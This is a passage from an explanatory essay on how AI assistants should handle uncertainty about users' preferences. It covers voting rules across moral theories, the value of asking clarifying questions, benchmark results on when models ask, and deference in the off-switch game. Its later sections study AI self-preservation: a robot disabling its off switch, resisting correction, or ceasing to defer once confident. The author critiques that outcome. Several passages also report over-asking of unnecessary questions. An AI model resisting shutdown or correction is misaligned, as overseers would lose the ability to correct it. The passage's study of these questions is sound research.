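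In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 under the utilitarian theory, −4 under the other theory), divert it towards two people as a compromise (−2 and −1), or do nothing and let it hit a larger group (a utilitarian penalty that grew with the size of the group, and 0 under the other theory). Apart from a few stray results, strategic voting never produced the compromise. Variance voting did, as long as the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

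But variance voting went wrong when the researchers added a "doomsday" option that scored −300 under one theory and −10 under the other. Neither theory favoured it, yet adding it changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases. The utilitarian theory's influence was used up on opposing doomsday, which left less for the choice between the other options, as happened with Mara's career answer when quitting was on the list. Removing clearly bad options would have worked here, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that to more complicated cases. The agents were tiny and the dilemmas artificial, but the experiments show that these flaws can change what a trained system does.

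More recently, researchers have asked whether credences should stay fixed. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) describe an assistant that plans holidays for Sally. She usually chooses good-value hotels, but on this trip she cares more about carbon emissions because she will hardly be in the hotel. It seems right that the weight on each of her values should vary between decisions. Mara's family might matter a great deal for the job and hardly at all for her choice of laptop.

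Szabo and Modgil also let credences vary between the options within a single decision, which is riskier. They return to the firefighting robot, now in a burning hospital, where it can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. It has 0.6 credence in one theory, which scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and 0.4 in another, which scores them at 4 and 3. Both theories favour the insulin. But the robot has little time to calculate consequences, and only the second theory's score for the patient comes from a simple rule that needs no calculation. The robot therefore raises its credence in the second theory to 0.87 when it evaluates the patient, and leaves the credences alone when it evaluates the insulin. The averages are

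- Insulin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Patient: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.6

The robot saves the patient, although both theories recommend the insulin. Szabo and Modgil proved that a class of rules can produce this kind of result. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the result isn't necessarily a fault.

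That defence isn't very convincing in this example. Both theories' scores for the insulin are equally unreliable, so rescaling the credences to add up to 1 removes the effect of that unreliability, and the robot treats two bad estimates as if they were good. If Mara's assistant knows little about life in the new city, it should widen its range of scores for accepting the job. If it instead gave more weight to a different version of Mara whenever it evaluated that option, it could choose something that every version of her would reject.

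### Leaving the ranking uncertain

All the rules so far aim to produce a decision even when the answers conflict. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from proofs in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of well-being. The proofs show that some principles that seem compelling individually together require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No ranking can satisfy all of these principles, and Eckersley expects the same problem wherever a system has to pursue several goals that can't be reduced to one another.

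He proposes two ways to represent this. The first is a *partial ordering*, in which the AI can regard two outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the comparisons in a circle must then be uncertain, because settling all but one would settle the last one too. The second is to give each comparison a probability. Any ranking violates at least one of the three comparisons in the circle above, so at least one of them must have a probability of 1/3 or more of being violated. For a circle of m comparisons, the minimum is 1/m.

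Eckersley also points out that when people can't say which of two options is better, AI systems usually assume they are indifferent or lack information, when they may instead be torn between goals they can't trade off. A small bonus could test which is true of Mara. An extra £500 should settle her choice if she is indifferent between accepting and declining, but probably won't if she is torn. In that case, an assistant that recorded her hesitation as a tie would be wrong about how much the decision mattered to her.

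Eckersley believes that averages and moral parliaments contain some version of the exchange-rate problem and do not escape the impossibility proofs. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful AI systems with uncertain goals would be less likely to take power away from people because they would be less sure of knowing best.

The AI still has to act when its ranking is uncertain. One rule Eckersley suggests is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. For Mara, declining has a 55% chance of being best and accepting has 45%, so an assistant that required a lead of 20 percentage points would ask her. Like favourite option, this rule leaves out the trial, because the trial has no chance of being best. The assistant could fix that by applying the margin to average scores across a range of plausible exchange rates.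 Declining leads by 3.45 points with the scores in the table, but falls behind the trial if the scores in the father column are multiplied by less than about 0.43. On that test, too, the assistant should ask Mara before declining, unless it has good reason to trust the 40.

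## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

A question to Mara is worth asking if her reply could change what the assistant does and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting her. The assistant can't judge this only by how much her possible reflective answers vary, because very different answers can lead to the same choice and a small doubt can matter a lot.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Mara wants her father's medicine sent to his flat rather than her brother's house. Sending it to the wrong place would lose her 100 points. The assistant has little uncertainty, but asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. If the assistant has no idea which of three friendly closing lines she would prefer for an email, it is much more uncertain, but asking would gain her almost nothing.

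### How much is an answer worth?

*Value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, not counting any downsides of finding it out. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley (1956) and Ronald Howard (1966). To calculate it, the assistant finds the score of the best option after each possible reply, averages these scores, weighting each by how likely the reply is, and subtracts the best average score it could get without asking.

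With the credences and scores from the job offer, the assistant would decline without asking, for an average of 11.5 points. If it knew which reflective answer was right, it would accept under the career answer, for 10 points, and decline under the family and father answers, for 10 and 40. Before finding out, it can therefore expect

0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 40 = 16,

so knowing the answer is worth 16 − 11.5 = 4.5 points.

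The assistant can get all 4.5 points by asking only whether Mara's career comes first. It accepts if she says yes and declines if she says no, since declining is best under both of the remaining answers. Asking a second question, about whether her family or her father matters more, would add no points, even though declining scores 10 in one case and 40 in the other. The standard deviation of the score for declining is still 14.4 after a "no", barely down from 14.9, so an assistant that asked whenever the spread was large would ask the second question anyway.

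Choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty doesn't work either. The table compares three questions, assuming Mara's replies are correct. It gives the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits, where one bit is what you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed.

| Question | Information gained | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does your career come first? | 0.99 bits | 4.5 points |
| Does living near your family come first? | 0.93 bits | 0 points |
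| Do you feel that you can't leave your father? | 0.72 bits | 2.55 points |

The family question is informative but wouldn't change the assistant's decision, because declining has the highest average whether she says yes or no. The father question is less informative overall, but a "no" would lead the assistant to ask for the six-month trial instead of declining.

The assistant could also ask Mara for an exchange rate between her career and her duty to her father. Suppose that, if her duty to her father comes first, declining is equally likely to be worth 40 points or 15, and the trial's score changes in proportion. Without asking, the assistant would decline, for an average of 9 points. If it learned that 15 was right, it would switch to the trial and gain 0.3 points, so the question is worth only 0.15. Asking whether her career comes first is still worth 4.5.

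All these calculations assume that a point is worth the same under every answer. If the assistant doubles every career score, the value of knowing the right answer rises from 4.5 to 8.85. If it doubles every father score instead, the value stays at 4.5, because the assistant was already going to decline in that case. So the assistant most needs an accurate estimate of how much Mara would lose if it wrongly turned down the job.

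### What does an interruption cost?

If an interruption makes Mara 1 point worse off, asking the career question still leaves her 3.5 points better off on average, while asking the follow-up question would leave her 1 point worse off. But the assistant has to measure a few minutes of her attention on the same scale as her career, which is no easier than comparing her reflective answers with each other.

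Counting questions is a crude way to measure this cost. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a charge for questions that are hard to read and another for questions that an agent could have avoided. A language model rates how useful the answer was likely to be at the moment the agent asked, on a scale up to 10. If the rating is v, the charge for avoidability is 1 − v/10, so a question rated 8 adds 0.2 and a question rated 2 adds 0.8, before weighting. The overall measure is

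utility = reward − λ × attention cost,

where λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Someone who hates interruptions has a high λ, and an agent serving them should ask less.

How disruptive a question is also depends on when it is asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey, who found that the timing of an interruption affects how a task turns out. Mara might not mind a message before dinner but might resent the same message during a call with her father.

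Telling an agent that its user is busy changes how it asks questions. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on tasks with missing details. It passed 56% of the checkpoints when the instructions described the user as a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a failure, and 64.9% when they described the user as a supervisor. But the average gain from each question was higher with the busy executive, at 0.13 on the study's measure compared with 0.09 with the supervisor. The agent seems to have skipped many of its less useful questions, but their answers would have helped with some of the tasks.

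Asking first is also worth less if Mara can easily correct a mistake. Suppose the employer would let her reverse a refusal tomorrow, but she would lose 1 point by doing so. If her career comes first, declining then scores 9 instead of 0. The average for declining rises to 15.55, and knowing the right answer tonight is worth only 0.45.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison. It estimates what the user might mean, then simulates how much it would gain by asking first, compared with acting and letting the user correct it. It asks a question if the gain outweighs the drawbacks. REVOIR completed more tasks and asked fewer questions than the alternatives, which included a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions and a method that chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove.

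*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar method with agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A threshold ignores how much is at stake, and developers have to tune it for each task. In 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the value-of-information method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. It scored up to 1.36 utility points higher than they did when asking a question carried a high penalty.

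### A rule that needs no probabilities

The assistant can sometimes tell that a question is unnecessary without using credences or scores. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose that it should act if at least one option is acceptable under every set of preferences the person might have, given what it knows. If each set of preferences allows some option, but no option is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If the person's requirements rule out every option, learning more about their preferences won't help, so the assistant should propose relaxing a requirement.

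In one example, four residents are choosing among four apartments. The rule is to pick the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is best. Given everyone's full rankings, the first apartment wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice.

Now suppose the one thing we don't know is whether a resident prefers the first apartment or the third. We don't need to ask, because two other residents already rank the third apartment last, so the first wins either way. If the one missing comparison is instead between the first and second apartments, a question is worth asking, because whichever of the two the resident likes less is their last choice, and the other one wins.

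The same method works when the missing information is the rule for combining the rankings. If the residents might want either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices, nobody needs to ask which, because the fourth apartment wins under both rules. If they might also want to protect the worst-off resident, the first apartment could win, so someone has to ask which rule they want. The fourth apartment still wins under two of the three rules, but that doesn't settle the choice, because nobody agreed to go with whichever apartment wins under the most rules.

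If "acceptable" means "best", this criterion is consistent with value of information. When one option is best under every reflective answer, asking which answer is right has no value, whatever the credences and however the assistant scales the columns. For Mara, no option is best under all three answers, so the assistant should ask. Once she says that her career doesn't come first, declining is best under both remaining answers, and the assistant should stop asking.

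However, the criterion doesn't measure how much a question is worth. If the career answer had a credence of only 0.001, the assistant would still have to ask, for an expected gain of 0.01 points. One strange run among a thousand simulated reflections could produce that credence.

A looser standard of acceptability causes a different problem. The trial scores at least 7 under every answer, so if anything above 6 were acceptable, the assistant would request the trial without consulting Mara. It would then average 8.05 points when asking one question could have got it 16. Mara might also find six months away unacceptable if she has concluded that she can't leave her father.

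### Do models ask only when they need to?

Li and colleagues tested whether language models can apply this criterion, using 4,320 puzzles in four domains: sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments, and matching two groups of people or things according to their preferences. The puzzles came in pairs with the same kind of gap or obstacle, but in one the model could simply act, and in the other it had to ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. A model that never simply acted could therefore get at most 50% right. A computer program calculated the exact answers.

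| Model | Right decisions | Both puzzles in a pair right | Errors where it should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% | 303 of 321 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% | 244 of 367 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 76.39% | 468 of 551 |

GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in over 99% of the puzzles that needed a question or a relaxed requirement, but in only 86% of those where it could have acted. A fourth model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, made the right decision 83.54% of the time, with 92 responses that hit the length limit counted as errors.

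This pattern makes some sense, because it is easy to notice that something is missing, but to show that it doesn't matter, a model has to solve the puzzle once for each possibility and compare the results. Claude Sonnet 5 was correct about 94% of the time on apartments and 96% on meetings, where each option is a single apartment or time slot. It was correct only about 80% of the time on sharing out objects and 79% on matching, where each option is a whole set of assignments.

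A model can ask unnecessary questions even when the task is simple. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the complete list of acceptable options for each possibility, so that it only had to check whether the lists overlapped. It got 451 of 480 cases right. In all 29 errors, several options were acceptable under every possibility, and the model asked about preferences instead of picking one. Mara's assistant would make the same mistake if it asked her to choose between two flights that suited her equally well.

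In a study by Li and colleagues, asking the right question was usually enough for GPT-6 Astra to solve a puzzle. They gave the model 540 puzzles that needed an intervention and replied to its question or proposal. It reached a correct final action in 99.07% of them, compared with 99.81% when it received the missing information without having to ask.

### How much did the answer format matter?

The models' decisions also depended on how the researchers asked for the answer. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 puzzles in three formats. The first used the original wording. The second listed every field a response had to contain, such as the two options a question should compare. The third also asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. A "fully correct" response had the right decision and passed an automatic check of its action, question or proposal.

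| Measure and format | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision, original wording | 92.59% | 85.74% | 92.08% |
| Right decision, fields spelled out | 94.58% | 90.56% | 95.79% |
| Right decision, fields and evidence | 97.59% | 94.21% | 96.99% |
| Fully correct, original wording | 50.79% | 32.18% | 50.83% |
| Fully correct, fields spelled out | 94.40% | 87.13% | 95.79% |
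| Fully correct, fields and evidence | 97.45% | 91.81% | 96.99% |

The very low "fully correct" scores with the original wording are mostly due to unclear instructions. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests, but the checker rejected all its responses because the field for the resulting action was missing or empty. The original wording did not always make clear that the action belonged in that field.

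Requiring evidence also changed the decisions themselves, even though the facts of each puzzle stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell from 7.4% to 2.4%. A model that has to write down the best option under each preference is more likely to notice when the best option is the same under all of them. Before asking a question, Mara's assistant could list what it would do after each possible reply, and not ask if every reply led to the same action.

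In another comparison, Li and colleagues built 540 pairs of puzzles with matching surface features, so that a model couldn't use those features to guess whether to ask. GPT-6 Astra got both puzzles right in 76.67% of pairs with the original wording and in 98.33% with the fields spelled out. For pairs about missing preferences, the figure rose from 43.89% to 97.78%. Any judgment of how well this model knows when to ask should therefore specify how it was told to answer.

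Other changes helped less. Letting models choose among four prepared responses raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 94.72% to 97.59% but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 90.56% to 83.43% and nearly doubled its unnecessary interventions. Adding a reminder about intervening made only a small difference when the required fields were already clear.

### Preferences that haven't formed yet

In those puzzles, every preference exists from the start and a direct question will reveal it. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 online shopping scenarios and 100 travel booking scenarios, with simulated users whose preferences are less straightforward. A user may have a firm requirement that they didn't mention, or a preference that they would give up if necessary. They may want something unavailable and have to settle for an alternative. Or they may form a preference only when the agent shows them something,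 like a runner who first hears of carbon-fibre plates when the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of the scenarios. The table shows how well it satisfied each kind of preference in the scenarios it completed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.804 | 0.884 |
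| Flexible | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Unavailable, with an alternative | 0.817 | 0.614 |
| Formed when the agent shows something | 0.226 | 0.651 |

A direct question can't uncover a preference that the user hasn't formed. The simulated users deflected general questions, so an agent had to mention the particular feature. Real people are probably more forthcoming when asked what else might matter to them. They are also noisier than simulated users, so the scores may not carry over. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

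The same thing could easily happen to Mara. If she had never considered that the employer might agree to a trial, asking whether she wants to accept or decline would not reveal that she would prefer a trial. The assistant would have to tell her that a trial was possible. But telling her about it may make her want it, so the worry about steering applies here too.

The researchers also tried prompting the models to think about their uncertainty before each step and say whether they needed to consult the user. The stronger models' results hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score went from 0.711 to 0.715 in shopping and from 0.810 to 0.816 in travel. Weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95.7% of travel tasks without the extra prompt and 22.5% with it.

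These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose models intervened too much, but the tasks were very different. Li and colleagues gave models a short puzzle and listed asking as one of a few labelled responses, while the agents in *ACCORD* had to decide for themselves to interrupt a long task. Shopping agents using GPT-4.1 typically sent the user just one message. A model that asks too much in one setting may therefore ask too little in another, so developers need to test it in the setting where people will use it.

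### Can developers train agents to ask well?

*ACCORD* concludes that better results will require training, not just prompting. One reason is that developers have mostly trained chatbots on ratings of single replies, and a question may look worse than a direct answer until the user replies. Newer methods reward a model for how the whole conversation turns out. The *ACCORD* experiments didn't train any agents, so they don't show how much such training would help with preferences that form during the interaction. REVOIR did better than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, which suggests that training alone may not beat an explicit calculation.

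That calculation needs reasonable probabilities, and agents are not yet good at supplying them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the current step number. The agents also became overconfident in the later stages, a pattern hidden by averaging over whole tasks.

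Even when an agent's confidence in each step is accurate, its chance of completing the whole task also depends on whether its errors tend to occur together. Suppose an agent is correctly 95% confident in each of ten steps. If its errors are independent, all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time. If the errors always occur together, because they all come from one early misunderstanding, the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real agents' steps were linked, so an agent can't work out its chance of success just by multiplying the probabilities for each step.

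In Mara's case, a wrong credence can lead the assistant to skip a useful question. If it gives the career answer a 5% chance when 45% would be right, and the other two answers keep their relative weights, it will value the career question at 0.5 points instead of 4.5. If interrupting her subtracts 1 point, it will decline the job without asking. Before relying on such a calculation, the assistant should check whether other reasonable credences would change its decision about asking.

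### What does OpenAI tell its models?

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". As an example of what could go wrong, it describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

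The latest update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated August 18, 2026, clarifies how assistants should respond to false premises, removes guidance written for older models and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The summary lists no change to the advice on clarifying questions, although it refers to other small edits. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has also included instructions for agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user and to prefer reversible actions.

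An assistant that considers which actions depend on such guesses is using a test close to Li and colleagues' criterion. If it would do the same thing under every plausible reading of a request, it has no need to ask which one is meant. But "as appropriate" leaves open how large the risk must be to justify an interruption. A value-of-information calculation could help decide that.

Users and developers can also adjust how often an assistant asks clarifying questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions as a guideline. Guidelines have the lowest authority in the Model Spec, below users' instructions, so Mara could tell an assistant that follows the Spec to ask her less often.

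### When more questions won't help

Suppose Mara's assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants the blinds closed this afternoon. It may have seen her in this situation only twice, or it may have seen her in it a hundred times and found that she closed them half the time. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* that a home assistant should respond differently in these two cases, even though the predicted probability is the same.

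If the assistant has seen one choice each way, a third observation moves the proportion to 67% or 33%. After 50 choices each way, another observation moves it by only about half a percentage point. Asking what she usually wants could teach the assistant a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. In the second case, it might do better to ask about the situation, for example whether she is working at her screen right now. If she has no settled preference even in that situation, An and colleagues suggest that the assistant stop looking for one. It could alternate between acceptable options, choose whichever is easiest to reverse, or ask only when the consequences are substantial.

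An and colleagues also suggest letting people set a budget for questions and checking whether the assistant is still learning. If its predictions are as uncertain after twenty replies as they were after ten, more of the same questions probably won't help. They present this as a vision for future assistants and report no experiments of their own. The hard part would be telling whether a person has no settled preference or is making choices that depend on something the assistant hasn't noticed. For example, Mara might close the blinds whenever she has a headache.

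The advice to stop asking also suits decisions about blinds better than decisions about jobs. Mara may have no settled preference about the job abroad because she has never had to choose between her career and her father. Asking her could then prompt her to form a preference, even though there is none yet to uncover. The decision is also hers, so the assistant has a reason to consult her even if her reply wouldn't improve its forecast.

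### What can Mara's reply reveal?

The question is worth 4.5 points if Mara's reply is certain to match her reflective answer. But she can only report what she wants now, and her view may depend on who has just phoned. Suppose her reply about whether her career comes first is equally likely to match her reflective conclusion whichever conclusion that is. The question's value then falls quickly as that likelihood drops.

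| How often her reply matches | Value of the question |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 2.9 points |
| 80% | 1.5 points |
| 70% | 0.4 points |
| 60% | 0 points |

At 80%, the assistant would no longer accept the job after a "yes", because the trial has the highest average. Below about 66%, it would decline the job whatever she answered, so it would have no reason to ask if it cared only about predicting her reflective answer.

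A better question could make Mara's reply more reliable. If the assistant asks "Shall I accept?", she may give the first answer that comes to mind. It could instead ask her to imagine an ordinary Tuesday in each life, or ask what she would want to know before deciding. If such a question raised the reliability of her reply from 70% to 90%, its value would rise by 2.5 points, so it would be worth asking unless the extra time and effort outweighed that gain. Nobody has measured these figures for a decision like hers, and the studies of clarifying questions described here mostly test whether an agent completed a task or satisfied preferences that the researchers had written in advance.

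Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposed text for documents like the Model Spec, says that an AI adviser should often ask clarifying questions to understand the person's situation, and that it can sometimes help most by getting them to think more clearly. The adviser should also give a recommendation if the person wants one and it has enough context. People would tire of an assistant that answered every request for advice with another question, even a thoughtful one.

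Mara can probably answer some questions reliably even tonight. She knows how ill her father is, whether he has told her to go, and whether she would want to speak to him before deciding. From the last answer, the assistant can learn something about which idealization procedure she trusts. Asking her to predict what she would want after a month of thought gives her the same problem the assistant couldn't solve, with less time to work on it.

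## When should the AI defer, and what should it do if the range never narrows?

Mara's assistant may ask good questions and still not know what she would want on reflection. It can then act on its best estimate or *defer*, which means leaving the decision to her even when it has its own view. The choice depends partly on which of them is more likely to be right and partly on whose decision it is. These considerations can conflict, especially once the assistant knows her well.

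### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without giving the person a chance to interfere, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which scores 0.

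Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average. If the robot waits and leaves its off switch alone, and the person always judges correctly, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 is a form of value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether the action is good.

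Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

That beats 2 only if e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot should wait if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 95% sure of its action should wait only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely certain never gains by waiting, and loses if the person makes any mistakes.

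The person's decision also has to depend on what the action is worth. If the robot waited for a coin toss instead of a person, it would go ahead half the time and average 1 point, which is worse than always going ahead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β)), where exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5 and the action is worth +10 or −10, the person is wrong 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 4.8 points. If the action is worth +1 or −1, the person is wrong 45% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.15 points, compared with 0.2 for going ahead. The robot should therefore refer big decisions to this person and make small ones itself.

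That is roughly how people use a good secretary. But it assumes that people judge well when the stakes are high, and Mara's decision about the job is both important and difficult. Some people also judge badly whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

Developers can't avoid this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In a simulation, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking good actions, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

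Later researchers made the robot learn what the person wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person reveals some preferences and the robot estimates the rest with a machine-learning model. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If they sometimes make mistakes, it leaves the switch on only if it accounts for its own uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives each of Mara's options a single score, so an assistant using one would have no such reason to consult her. But uncertainty isn't always enough to make a robot defer. In the example above, if the person's error rate is 0.45, the robot would go ahead even though it is unsure about the action.

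The person and the robot may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that the robot can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, and has no reason to defer if it knows everything they know. It also found that when each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information or the robot less can make the robot defer less. So telling Mara more about the job won't necessarily give the assistant a stronger reason to leave the choice to her.

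### Handing over to whoever does better

Research on *learning to defer* treats handing over a decision as one more action a system can choose. The system should hand over the decisions that the other party would make better, which may not be the ones the system is least sure about.

Suppose an assistant makes two kinds of decision for Mara in equal numbers. It guesses which flight connections are too tight and is right 70% of the time, while Mara would be right 60% of the time. It also judges what news her father would want to hear and is right 85% of the time, while she would be right 95% of the time. If it leaves the connections to Mara because it is less sure about them, the two of them get 72.5% of the decisions right, compared with 82.5% if it leaves the news for her father to her instead.

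Lin and colleagues make a similar point about agents that carry out long tasks. An agent deciding whether to stop or ask for help needs to know whether intervening would change the outcome, and a high chance of failure doesn't show that it would. If Mara knows no more than the assistant about whether a train will be late, interrupting her won't make a delay less likely.

As *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out, learning to defer treats the person as a decision maker who doesn't learn. But Mara learns with practice, and if the assistant handled every decision it was slightly better at, she would get less of it and the gap between them might grow. The method also needs some way of telling who was right, such as the arrival times that airlines publish, and there is no such record of what Mara would have wanted after a month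 of thought.

### The Mara who decides is the present one

In the off-switch game, the ideal judge knows what is good for them. But the assistant can only defer to Mara as she is tonight. If the assistant aims to do what she would want on reflection, e is the rate at which her decisions tonight differ from the answers she would give on reflection, and it could be high.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot loses by always obeying a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. At each step, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. If Mara's first nine orders are for aisle seats and her tenth is for a window seat, the robot might treat the tenth as a mistake.

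Milli and colleagues proved that the best such robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one if its model of the person is right, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, because an obedient robot can only be as good as its orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway. Disobeying eventually helps most when the person makes many mistakes, but the robot takes longer to learn what that person wants because their orders are less informative.

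This changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant thinks Mara's job decision depends only on career progress and time away from her father, and that a six-month trial offers half as much of each as accepting. Whatever weights it gives them, the trial's score is halfway between the scores for accepting and declining, so the trial is never the best option. If Mara tells the assistant to ask for the trial, it will conclude that she has made a mistake. But she might want the trial to find out what the job is like, which the assistant's model doesn't include.

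In simulations, robots that were missing relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still outperformed the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also tested a way for the robot to notice when its model of the person is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the preferences that would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on those preferences. With the kind of estimate they used, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot's model probably can't explain the person's orders, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than an ordinary one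 when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. Mara's assistant could use a similar test and treat an instruction it can't explain as evidence that its picture of her is wrong.

The assistant can also be wrong about how often Mara makes mistakes. If she errs 20% of the time in the original example, deferring is worth 4 points. But an assistant that thinks she errs 45% of the time values deferring at only 1.5 points, so it goes ahead, which is worth 2. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality may resist correction even though its designers made it uncertain.

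Treating reflective answers as the standard makes this error easier to make. Milli and colleagues model mistakes as random slips by someone who already knows what they want, so an assistant can infer what that person wants from many days of orders. The gap between Mara's present wishes and her reflective ones isn't random, so an assistant would have to estimate it from simulations that nobody can check, and it would trust Mara less as it trusted those simulations more.

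### When the AI has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to defer only while the person knows something it doesn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a blog post about this approach, illustrates this with a sealed envelope. You tell an AI that your goals are in the envelope, which it can't open, and that it should pursue them. It guesses that they are about paperclips. When you tell it to stop, it stops, because you know what is in the envelope.

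But the AI keeps learning about the envelope from everything you say and do. Suppose that, in the original example, it raises its confidence that the action is good from 60% to 99%. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it should wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. The problem of *fully updated deference* is that this reason to defer disappears once the AI has learned all it can.

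An AI that foresees this may resist sooner. If e is 0.1, deferring now is worth 5 points. If the AI could keep control, use other evidence to find out whether the action is good, and act only if it is, it would get 6 points, minus any loss from the delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warned that if a robot could learn what a person wants from sources other than that person, it might disable its off switch, study those sources and then decide. In their game, the person is the only source.

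A defender of the approach can reply that there is nothing wrong with this if the AI has correctly learned what Mara wants, since her veto could then only get in the way. The danger arises when the AI has learned the wrong thing, because its starting assumptions ruled out the truth or its model of her was faulty. Any method that learns what people want has this problem.

I think this reply identifies the right danger but doesn't remove it. People want an off switch largely because an AI may be wrong in ways it can't detect. When 930 of 1,000 simulated Maras turned down the job, the assistant had little reason to be confident if all of them had inherited the same assumption about daughters. An assistant that stopped deferring when it was confident would stop in cases like this, where it may be wrong without being able to tell.

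Uncertainty that never goes away doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the 60:40 split is irreducible spread, and the assistant can learn nothing from Mara's decision tonight about which answer she would reach on reflection. Waiting for her decision then has no benefit, and the assistant should go ahead for its 2 points. In the off-switch game, an AI has a reason to defer only if the person can help to resolve its uncertainty.

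That conclusion depends on treating Mara's decision as a forecast. If Carlsmith is right that some choices create their own answers, the job may be one of them. In that case, no answer exists until Mara decides, so she can't fail to match it and the assistant can't learn it from her emails. This seems to me a good reason to defer on some of the biggest decisions, but it doesn't cover cases like Fred's, where the diamond is in one box whatever he decides.

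### Whose decision is it?

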